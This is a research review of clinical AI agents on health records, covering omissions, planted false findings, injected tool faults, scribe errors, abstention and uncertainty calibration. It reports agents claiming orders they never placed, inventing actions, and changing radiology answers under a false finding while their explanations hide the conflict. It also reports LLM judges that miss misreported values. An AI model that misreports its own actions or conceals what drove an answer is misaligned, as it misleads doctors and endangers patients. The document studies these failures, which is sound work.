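Of the twelve models given the full test, the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt. Averaged across models, half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning, 19% actions, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. In the two models examined more closely, documentation failures came mostly from errors earlier in the run.

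Running an agent again is a weak safeguard. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about 10% of tasks and at least once in three attempts on about 85%. The reported figures were 28% and 57%, so the agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. A doctor who got the same answer twice would therefore have less reassurance than if the attempts were independent.

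### What the search leaves out

Many records are too long for a language model to process at once, so software first searches for the relevant parts and passes only those to the model. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that the information lost in this process deserves more attention than invented information. The paper describes two kinds of loss, one where the search misses an important fact and one where the search returns the fact but the model leaves it out of the answer. The adrenal case is closer to the second, since the agent had the telephone note and wrote a plan that contradicted it.

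The usual defence against hallucinations is to link each statement in a summary to its source. A doctor who doubts that a patient had a stroke in 2021 can click on the link and read the original note. But if the summary leaves out the stroke, there is nothing to link. The doctor can rule out omissions only by reading the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. In an ongoing interview study by the lead author, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer asked.

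Omissions are also hard for researchers to count. To calculate what share of the relevant notes a search finds, they need to know how many relevant notes exist, but nobody can label every note for every question. The standard solution is to run several search systems, have people judge the top results from each, and treat the notes judged relevant as the full set. Suppose these systems together find 80 relevant notes, and a hospital's own tool finds 60 of them, for a score of 75%. If no system found another 40 relevant notes, the true figure is 50%.

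Roberts and colleagues expect this problem to outlast hallucinations, because search methods have improved more slowly than language models. In a 2020 competition to search the COVID-19 literature, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round, although newer methods outperformed it once there was data to tune them. Models that can process longer inputs will help, but records are growing as hospitals exchange more data.

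This is an opinion article, and its authors know of no large study of how omissions affect clinical tools. Only 12% of failed checks in PhysicianBench concerned retrieval, but that figure may understate the effect of omissions because the researchers sorted failures by what each check tested, not by the original cause. A wrong conclusion caused by a missing note would count as a reasoning failure. The figure also may not apply to summary tools that search only once, since agents can search again for a note they missed.

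### False details that the model accepts

A search can also return a false statement. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 fictional cases and planted one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease in each. One example, reported in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, was a blood test called "serum neurostatin". The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

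Across six models and several settings, this happened in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness of the output made no significant difference.

These rates don't carry over directly to errors in real records, because the experiment tested an easier kind of detection on models that are now old. Serum neurostatin doesn't exist, so a model with good general knowledge could detect the problem from the text alone. But a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record is believable, so detecting it requires a second source.

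A 2026 follow-up by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* used more realistic material, including hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts with false medical claims. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge summaries. The worst model accepted 63.6%, and OpenAI's GPT models did best. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Accounts of the study's size differ. A commentary posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and over a million prompts.

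The result for discharge summaries is worrying because agents rely on such documents. In the work described in the previous section, Kwon and colleagues also found that discharge summaries had the largest share of statements unsupported by the rest of the record.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when record-searching tools don't work as designed. They used fault injection, introducing known errors and observing the result. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, builds on public tasks, such as finding a patient's latest test result or placing an order, in a simulated record system. After removing duplicates and setting some tasks aside for development, they had 255 test tasks involving 88 groups of patients. Sixty tasks required a change to the record.

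They introduced six classes of fault. Not every fault applies to every task, so each model configuration had 806 faulty runs under each method of handling faults.

| Fault class | What the agent receives | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | A rejected search, because the tool now expects a different field name | 152 |
| Transient service error | A temporary error message | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | An outdated result | 71 |
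| Patient mismatch | Results from another patient | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | A preliminary result that conflicts with the authoritative one | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | A timeout that leaves the fate of the order unknown | 120 |

The first two faults are easy to notice because the agent gets an error message. Stale results and results from another patient look normal unless the agent checks the date and the patient's identity. Other experiments have shown agents writing to records despite mismatched identities. In the last class of fault, the researchers carried out the order in only half of the runs but sent the agent the same message in all of them.

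The researchers tested nine configurations of eight models, one of which ran both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. Without faults, the share of tasks completed with safe success (a correct answer, every required change and no forbidden one) ranged from 13% for Llama-3.1-8B to 88% for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. To separate the effect of the faults from the models' limited abilities, the researchers looked at the tasks that each configuration had solved without faults. When they introduced faults into those tasks, the agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs. These figures include runs in which the agent never reached the faulty tool, so the failure rate in runs where the agent encountered a fault may have been higher.

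The timeouts recreate the dropped connection from the first section, where a second attempt may duplicate a prescription. In the 60 runs where the order had gone through, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode created 5 duplicates on its own and 51 when the software followed an ordinary retry policy.

The models in this experiment were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger commercial models would probably handle some of the faults better. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, found that its weakest open-weight agents invented clinical information, including actions they had never taken, while agents built on recent Claude and GPT models largely did not. But after a timeout, any model has to check the record to find out whether an order exists, because the timeout message is the same either way.

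The failure rates also don't show how often agents fail in hospitals, because Zhan and colleagues chose how many faults to introduce. Their study doesn't measure how often real record systems time out or return another patient's results. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, even a 68% failure rate would add few failures to each day's work.

### Checking reads and writes

The same researchers built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent searches for a test result, MedGuard fetches the authoritative version, retrieves further pages of results, and checks that each result belongs to the right patient and the right test. It keeps only results with a status of final, amended or corrected. It also corrects search terms when the system's public documentation shows the new field name, and retries failed searches a limited number of times.

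Before MedGuard sends an order, it checks the record for equivalent orders. If the request times out, it checks again. If there is one new matching order, the first attempt worked. If there is none, MedGuard sends the order once more. If there are several, or if the check fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

On the tasks that each configuration could solve without faults, MedGuard raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Across all tasks, the rate for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode rose from 44.8% to 88.6% under faults, about the same as without faults. None of the nine configurations created a duplicate order in the 60 timeout runs in which the first order had gone through.

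In a follow-up with four models, three did clearly better with MedGuard than with instructions to follow a checklist for verifying patients, evidence and orders. Agents given the checklist had the same tools. For the model GPT-OSS-20B, safe success under faults was 70.0% without help, 69.4% with the checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. When the agents only answered questions about records from a different source, no model did significantly better with MedGuard than with instructions.

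More seriously, MedGuard sometimes made the record less safe. In the 202 faulty runs that required an action, the number of forbidden changes, such as duplicate orders, incorrect orders or orders for the wrong patient, fell with MedGuard from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5-9B. But it rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, and two other configurations also got worse. This is probably because a weak agent often fails before it writes anything, and once MedGuard removes the obstacle, the agent places a wrong order. MedGuard checks whether the order reached the record, but not whether the patient should have it.

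The opposite trade-off appeared in another set of tasks, in which agents acted on data from a different source. With MedGuard, Qwen3.5-9B's forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero, but its successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one about failed verification, and the agent kept repeating the same invalid requests. Counting only forbidden changes would have made this result look like an improvement.

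MedGuard's method for orders also assumes that nobody else is writing to the record and that new orders show up immediately. When the researchers hid a successful order from the next search, all four models failed in all 60 runs. MedGuard finds no new order in this situation, so its rule is to send another. This is a serious limitation in a hospital, where several people and programs may write to one patient's record at the same time. It would be more reliable for the record system to give each order a unique number and reject a second order with the same number.

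### When AI-written notes become input

Software can change the record through notes as well as orders. Note-writing tools, often called AI scribes, add text to it after every visit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors playing the patients, some were American visits, and the researchers wrote the rest.

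Language models then flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes that seemed important enough to examine. Two models from different companies tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 were confirmed. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital would supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%.

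Many of the errors concerned allergies and medicines, which are the most dangerous facts for a later system to get wrong. Some notes of telephone calls contained a physical examination. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. In another kind of error, the note recorded a treatment as given although the doctor had mentioned it and then taken it back.

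The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers changed only the reviewing model's instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones, so the share of these notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. Human checks suggest that the main figure is not inflated. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The physician also judged that nine important-looking errors were real, although the models had rejected them.

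Other studies have produced very different numbers, partly because they count different things. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In another company's study, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This second rate is per sentence, and errors add up over the sentences in a note just as they do over an agent's steps. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination.

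Any error that the doctor misses before signing stays in the record, so later software can treat an invented examination of a rash as one a doctor performed. Roberts and colleagues include note-writing among the tasks that can draw on the record, so a scribe may also use an old note to write a new one and repeat an earlier scribe's mistake.

Copying errors from one note to the next can multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scribe adds one serious error in every 20 notes and doctors catch 20% of the errors in each draft. If the scribe writes every note from scratch, there will be 4 errors per 100 signed notes. If each draft also carries over the errors in the previous signed note, they accumulate until doctors catch as many as the scribe adds. There are then 20 errors per 100 signed notes, five times as many. The multiplier is one divided by the share of errors doctors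 catch, so it would be two if they caught half.

Fox and colleagues gave their scribes no earlier notes, so their study cannot show how often such errors carry over in practice. The calculation may also overestimate how often doctors would catch them, because a statement that has appeared in five previous notes looks well established. Storing the source of each statement in the record would partly solve this problem. Software could then treat five copies of a scribe's sentence as one piece of evidence, and a doctor who doubted it could check the recording of the original visit, if the hospital still had it.

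## Do agents notice bad data and report their own failures?

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a patient's latest potassium level, and the search returns another patient's result. A safe agent would detect that the patient numbers don't match and abstain, meaning it would decline to answer or act because the evidence is insufficient. It would tell the doctor why it had no answer, so that she could look for the right result herself. It would also report truthfully what it had done, without claiming, for example, to have repeated a search it ran only once.

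An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. In the adrenal case from the previous section, the agent called the telephone note very informative but still wrote a plan that contradicted it, although Liu and colleagues had instructed it to base its reasoning on the data it retrieved. It committed to an early interpretation and ignored later evidence, which *RealICU* (2026), a test of agents on intensive care data, lists among the most serious ways agents fail.

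### Questions that the record cannot support

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents abstain when they should. The researchers generated 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, a public database with the hospital records of 365,000 patients. In each pair, one question has an answer in the database and the other differs in a single condition that makes it unanswerable.

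The researchers changed only the questions, not the database, although they call the unanswerable questions "noise", which suggests errors in the records. Their test shows whether an agent notices that a question rests on a false assumption, as when a doctor misremembers a patient's history, but not whether it would notice a wrong entry in the database.

The false assumptions come at three levels:

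- Record level: the question needs a record that doesn't exist. For example, it asks when a patient had a certain heart test for the second time, but she had it only once.
- Value level: the record exists, but the value is missing or contradicts the question. One question asks what dose a patient received at the second insulin entry, and that entry says that staff gave none.
- Query level: the records and values exist, but no combination of them fits the question. For example, it asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0, and the only dose came an hour before that result.

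An agent succeeds on an unanswerable question only if it returns an empty answer and its searches found evidence that the condition fails, so an agent that refuses without searching scores zero. Another language model, GPT-5.2, checks the evidence.

The researchers tested seven large models on 1,008 of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of questions the models handled correctly. For the last column, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, asking the model to check for supporting evidence before answering.

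| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of all seven | 62.2 | 37.9 | 40.1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, which ran without its extended reasoning mode, while GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

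OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 had an overall score of 28.5%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but the two models failed in different ways. Claude returned an empty answer to about 29% of the unanswerable questions and nearly always had evidence when it did. GPT-4.1 returned an empty answer to 80.6% of them, but had adequate evidence for only about a third of those empty answers. A doctor would get too many unsupported answers from Claude and refusals she couldn't rely on from GPT-4.1.

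Most of these failures would be silent. GPT-5.4 failed on 44.2% of the unanswerable questions, and in nearly all of those cases its tools reported no error. In the insulin example, it retrieved the complete list of entries, skipped the one marked as not given, and reported the dose from the next entry as if it were the one the question asked about.

About a quarter of the unanswerable questions ask for a statistic about a group with fewer than five members, which the agent's instructions forbid it to report. These questions have little to do with missing evidence, and GPT-5.4 handled only 21.5% of them correctly. But the privacy rule doesn't explain the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. On questions about single patients, the seven models averaged 77% when there was an answer and 50% when there wasn't, a slightly larger drop than in the full test.

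The scoring is also strict. One question asked for the earliest potassium result from a patient's first hospital stay, and wrongly assumed that the stay included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5.4 explained that the first stay had no such diagnosis and gave the potassium result from the second stay, which did have one. The researchers count this as a failure. The answer might have been useful to a doctor who read the explanation, but someone who read only the number could have mistaken a result from more than six years later for the one requested.

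Qiao and colleagues give no scores for models newer than these. They used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 only to produce examples for training smaller models. The figures may therefore understate what the best current models can do, but we can't assume the gap has closed until someone tests them.

### Training helps more than instructions

The added instruction raised the average score on unanswerable questions by only about two points. Training had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, started at 12.1% on answerable questions and 5.9% on unanswerable ones. The researchers first trained it on examples of successful runs and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Its scores rose to 70.4% and 62.6%, and it did better on unanswerable questions than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

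The model had an advantage on this test because its training questions came from the same database and the researchers rewarded it using the same scoring method. But it did just as well on the half of the test questions whose structures did not appear in training. Gains on other tests were less consistent. A version of the model trained with a different reinforcement method improved from 35.4% to 51.2% on one outside set of questions about medical records, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on a harder one.

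### Entries from the wrong patient

*Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint from October 2025, describes an experiment that did alter the records. Agents received a batch of ten emergency department visits by the same patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from each visit's header into the patient's record, but could write "UNKNOWN" if they were uncertain. In each altered batch, the researchers tampered with one visit by replacing its header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age.

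Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total. GPT-4.1 marked a swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never detected the two subtler changes. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, but it left out a response in 12.6% of cases. Such an omission may keep a wrong code out of the record, but it doesn't alert anyone that two patients' data have been mixed up.

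This evidence is narrow because the task was clerical, the instructions were to copy codes, and the named models are now more than a year old. An agent that reads a whole chart to make a diagnosis has more chances to notice that the patient has changed, although it also has more to read. The results are most relevant to agents that file documents or transfer codes between systems, where people may not check each entry.

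A hospital can check record numbers with an ordinary program instead of relying on the model. A program that compares two numbers will catch every one-digit difference, and the MedGuard software that Zhan and colleagues built already checks that each result belongs to the right patient. A header with the right number above another patient's diagnoses is harder to detect because it takes medical judgement, such as noticing a pregnancy code in the record of an 80-year-old man.

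### Explanations that leave out the conflict

An agent may change its answer because of a false finding without mentioning the change in its explanation. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The false finding was either the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could call or a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

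Claude Opus 5, the most advanced of the four models, gave 13 correct first answers in this comparison. It abandoned one of them after the false tool result and ten after the false statement from the radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least advanced, abandoned most of its correct answers in both versions.

Changing an answer because a radiologist disagrees may be reasonable, since Opus 5 was right about only 72% of the images by itself and a real radiologist would probably do better. Its explanations are more worrying. On one image, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal curve and that nothing suggested overinflated lungs. After the false statement, it reported overexpanded lungs and the loss of that curve. It said that this agreed with the radiologist, but didn't mention that it had just reported the opposite.

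This was typical of the wrongly changed answers, which the researchers examined in eleven combinations of model and set-up. In ten, no explanation mentioned a conflict with the claim, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did. Most explanations cited the image as the reason for the new answer. A doctor who read one would see a confident reading of the scan and have no reason to suspect the report that influenced it.

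The study used so few images that its percentages are only rough, and all the models came from one company. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models tested, also labelled the explanations, and no human checked its labels. The study can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference, because the two findings also arrived in different formats, and the models saw the tool's finding only if they called the tool.

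### Actions that never happened

An agent can also report that it has done something, such as placing an order, when it hasn't. This error, called a false completion, may be worse for the patient than an open refusal, because the doctor believes the treatment is on its way.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested three ways of catching this and other errors. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs on short tasks in a simulated record system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. To create a false completion, for example, Ghafouri deleted the order but kept the agent's claim to have placed it.

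The benchmark's own grader compares the agent's answer or orders with a reference solution. A rule checker checks the agent's steps, for example whether the agent looked up the required laboratory result before ordering a drug and submitted every order it claimed to have submitted. A language-model judge reads the run and assesses whether it was correct and safe. The table shows the percentage of faulty runs that each method caught when the judges could see the whole run. The last column is the average of six judges.

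| Error | Runs | Grader | Rule checker | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 99 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 49 |
| False completion | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 95 |

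The grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, because the final order was still correct. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's level may pass the test by luck, but doing the same on the ward may be dangerous. In Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, which also tests agents on patient charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the leaders on raw accuracy, but it falls below all but one of the Claude and Codex systems when answers reached by shortcuts are excluded.

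The judges had the most trouble with misreported values, where the agent states a result that differs from the one in the record. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 of the judges' "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge identified the contradiction with the record but still called the run safe. Agents can also detect a conflict and fail to act on it.

With only the agent's final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. They did much better when they could also see the agent's actions and the data that the record system had returned. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance further and made misreported values harder to catch, perhaps because a fluent argument for a wrong number makes the number look right. Hospitals that review agents should therefore keep the log of searches and orders, and not rely on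 the agent's summary alone.

The rule checker's perfect scores are partly a result of the test's design, because Ghafouri started from runs that passed the checker and then, in most cases, broke one of its rules. The checker missed all 60 wrong codes. But its result for false completions probably applies to real systems, since software can always compare a claimed order with the list of orders submitted. Flagging every run that either the checker or a majority of the judges rejected caught 97% of the errors.

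Ghafouri also ran the checker on 1,260 unaltered runs by two open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B. It flagged 25% of them, most often for missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions reported as completed but never submitted. The study gives no separate rate for false completions. All but nine of the flagged runs had also failed the grader, but grading requires correct answers known in advance, which a hospital doesn't have for its real patients. A doctor who is falsely told that an order was placed can find out only by checking the record.

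### Comparing the record with the patient's account

All of these tests treat the record, or a reference answer drawn from it, as correct. An agent that talks to patients also has what they tell it, and either source can be wrong. Many conversational systems store what users say and overwrite old facts with new ones. If a patient says she has stopped her blood pressure tablets, such a system simply updates its memory. An agent that relies only on the record would make the opposite mistake and assume she is still taking them.

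*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the health company Verily that stores the patient's account separately from the clinical record, which the agent can't change. One language-model step extracts facts from the conversation and adds them to the patient's account. A further step compares each new fact with the record and classifies it as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap (something relevant that the record lacks) or clinically irrelevant. The model is instructed to give less weight to an old medication list, but to take an allergy seriously however old the entry is.

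This design would suit the woman in an earlier section whose COVID-19 shots at another clinic never reached her doctor's record. Her remark about the shots would count as a gap, which someone could then correct at its source.

To test the system, the researchers took 432 real text-message sessions between 26 patients and human health coaches and added 243 artificial sessions, each with a planned discrepancy, such as a patient who had stopped a drug. GPT-4o detected 84.4% of the discrepancies when the comparison step received accurate facts, but 70.8% when it received the facts produced by the extraction step. The extraction step lost some details. In one type of case, it merged a remark about not taking a medicine into a general note on lifestyle and dropped the name of the drug. The full system missed 20 of the 83 discrepancies that the researchers had labelled critical for safety.

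The full system did worse with the newer GPT-5.4, detecting 56.4% of discrepancies. The model's stored facts were slightly more accurate, but it flagged discrepancies less readily. Hospitals that replace a model with its successor should therefore repeat their tests, even if the new model is better in general.

The system reported no contradictions in the real sessions, which the researchers take as evidence that it doesn't invent conflicts. This evidence is limited because the system rarely used that label anyway, and classified 86% of the planned discrepancies it found as gaps. The records were also fictional, generated by a program and matched to the patients by age, sex and likely illnesses. The system reported about 187 gaps in the real sessions, or one for every two or three sessions, but these came from comparing real people with fictional records, so they don't show how many useful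 or useless flags it would raise in a clinic.

Pugh and colleagues also leave open what should happen after the software flags something. It could ask the patient, alert a doctor or save the question for the next visit, and each choice gives the work to a different person.

### Missed conflicts and needless refusals

A useful agent must recognize questions it can't answer without refusing those it can. When Qiao and colleagues trained a small model only on unanswerable questions, it handled 51.8% of those correctly but none of the answerable ones. When trained only on answerable questions, it got 35.4% of those right and 1.1% of the unanswerable ones. With an equal mix and the same number of examples, it scored about 30% on both.

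Which agent is better for a hospital depends on how often its staff ask unanswerable questions. In EHR-RobustGym, Kimi-K2.5 handled 82.4% of answerable and 37.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 74.6% and 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek has the better average because half of the test questions are unanswerable. If only 50 out of 1,000 questions in a real clinic were unanswerable, the two models would fail as follows.

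| | Failures on 950 answerable questions | Failures on 50 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 167 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 241 | 23 |

DeepSeek would avoid 8 unsupported answers or unfounded refusals on unanswerable questions but fail on 74 more answerable ones. That is worthwhile only if a failure on an unanswerable question does at least nine times as much harm as a failure on an answerable one. This might be true for a question about a drug dose, but it almost certainly isn't for one about the date of a past X-ray, especially as some of the extra failures would be wrong answers rather than refusals.

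Checking software has the same problem. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of an agent's runs contain an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of runs contain one. Reviewers therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms as agents improve.

Making an agent more willing to act can also lead it to make more harmful suggestions. In *RealICU*, an agent design called ICU-Evo, running on GPT-5.4, suggested the right action over 20 percentage points more often than a simpler system that searched the record and answered, but the rate of harmful suggestions doubled, from 0.234 to 0.473. The agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it.

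Developers can choose a point on this scale by making an agent abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, as the TrustEHRAgent system does. They can also set different rules for different tasks. Software should always block an order when the patient numbers don't match, because the refusal delays the doctor by only a minute or two. For questions, an agent often has an option between answering and refusing. In the potassium example, it could have started by saying that the first stay had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, then given the results from both stays with their dates.

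## How can a system measure its own uncertainty?

An agent that abstains when its confidence is low is safe only if its confidence is usually low when it is wrong. A language model will produce a confidence figure on request, but it is harder to get one that matches how often the system is right. A single figure also doesn't show why the system is uncertain, and what a clinician can do about the uncertainty depends on its cause.

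### Two types of uncertainty

Suppose a sepsis model gives two patients each a 15% risk of sepsis. The first patient's data is complete, and the model has learned from thousands of similar patients, 15% of whom developed sepsis. More data of the same kind would not change the figure, because patients with identical records still have different outcomes. The second patient has a rare immune disease that hardly appears in the training data. Her 15% is little more than a guess, and a model with more examples might put her risk at 5% or 40%.

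Researchers call the first patient's uncertainty aleatoric and the second's epistemic. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to biological variability and measurement noise, and epistemic uncertainty to gaps in what the model has learned. A clinician should treat aleatoric uncertainty as a real risk and manage it, for example by checking the first patient more often. When the uncertainty is epistemic, the clinician should get more data or a specialist's opinion and not let software decide automatically. According to the paper, most clinical AI systems merge both types into one score, so the clinician can't tell which response is appropriate.

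One way to separate them is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Five such models might give the first patient risks of 14%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 16%, and the second patient risks of 2%, 5%, 8%, 25% and 35%. The average is 15% for both, but the wide spread for the second patient shows epistemic uncertainty. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low, because models trained on the same wrong labels can all give similar wrong risks.

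Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty caused by missing patient information is reducible. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen for pain but leaves out their age and symptoms. It classifies the resulting uncertainty as irreducible because even a perfectly trained model could not work out the missing facts from that question. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) classifies uncertainty from missing patient data as reducible because someone can collect the data. The second view is more useful to clinicians because it points to something they can do.

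### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 15% of the patients to whom it gives a 15% risk have the outcome. To check this, researchers group patients with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the share who had the outcome. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Developed sepsis | Observed risk | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
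| 600 | 5% | 18 | 3% | 2 |
| 300 | 20% | 36 | 12% | 8 |
| 100 | 60% | 36 | 36% | 24 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (patients in group / all patients) × |observed risk − predicted risk|

For the table, this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. But the gap is 24 points, four times the average, among the 100 patients at highest risk, whose treatment probably depends most on the system's estimate.

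This model ranks its patients well even though its probabilities are too high. Each prediction is five-thirds of the observed risk, so the order of the patients doesn't change, and the AUC depends only on that order. Errors like this can arise when developers build a model in a hospital where sepsis is more common than where the model is used, which is a form of dataset shift. Conversely, a model that gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 9% has a calibration error of zero, since 90 of them developed sepsis, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

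Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training. Hekler and Buettner mention two methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, that take little computing power and work with existing systems. For a yes-or-no prediction, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is a number chosen to fit known outcomes. With T = 2, a 90% prediction becomes 75%, because its odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1. This helps when predictions are too extreme in both directions. It would make the model in the table worse for most patients, because it would also raise the 20% predictions to 33%. Platt scaling suits this model better because it can also shift all the predictions down. Both methods need recent outcomes from the hospital that uses the model, and neither improves its ranking of patients.

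### Confidence scores for language models

A risk model outputs a probability, but a language model outputs text, so researchers have to derive a confidence score another way. The simplest way is to ask the model to answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This rating is easy to understand, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities can also serve as a confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the probability of the token "B" is the score for answer B. Users can get this score only if the developer gives them access to the probabilities. It is harder to interpret for a long answer, because the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

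A third approach is to ask the system the same question repeatedly, with a setting that makes its answers vary at random. The confidence score is the share of answers that agree. If 12 of 15 answers name pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the score is 80%.

Semantic entropy refines this approach for free text. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied it to questions about medical images. They collected 15 answers to each question and had the same model compare them in pairs. Two answers went into the same group only if each implied the other, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as one answer. The entropy is then

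entropy = −sum over groups of p × log₁₀ p

where p is the share of answers in a group. It is 0 if all 15 answers mean the same and about 1.18 if no two do. If 12 answers say pulmonary embolism, 2 say pneumonia and 1 says pleurisy, the entropy is 0.27. If one more answer changes from pulmonary embolism to pneumonia, it rises to 0.32. Other researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. *Calibrated?* (2026), for instance, divides the entropy by its maximum for four answer options and subtracts the result from one to get a confidence score.

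Agreement between answers measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In one case from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly described a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. Bad data can easily produce such cases, because all 15 answers may rely on the same wrong entry.

### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

For a confidence score, the AUC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one.

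In older models, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, mostly in mid-2024, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The AUC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers was between 0.51 and 0.70 for stated confidence and between 0.70 and 0.87 for token probability. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100% confidence but got about 60% of the questions right. On a Chinese nursing examination, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four systems rated their confidence at 8 or higher for 88% to 94% of their wrong answers.

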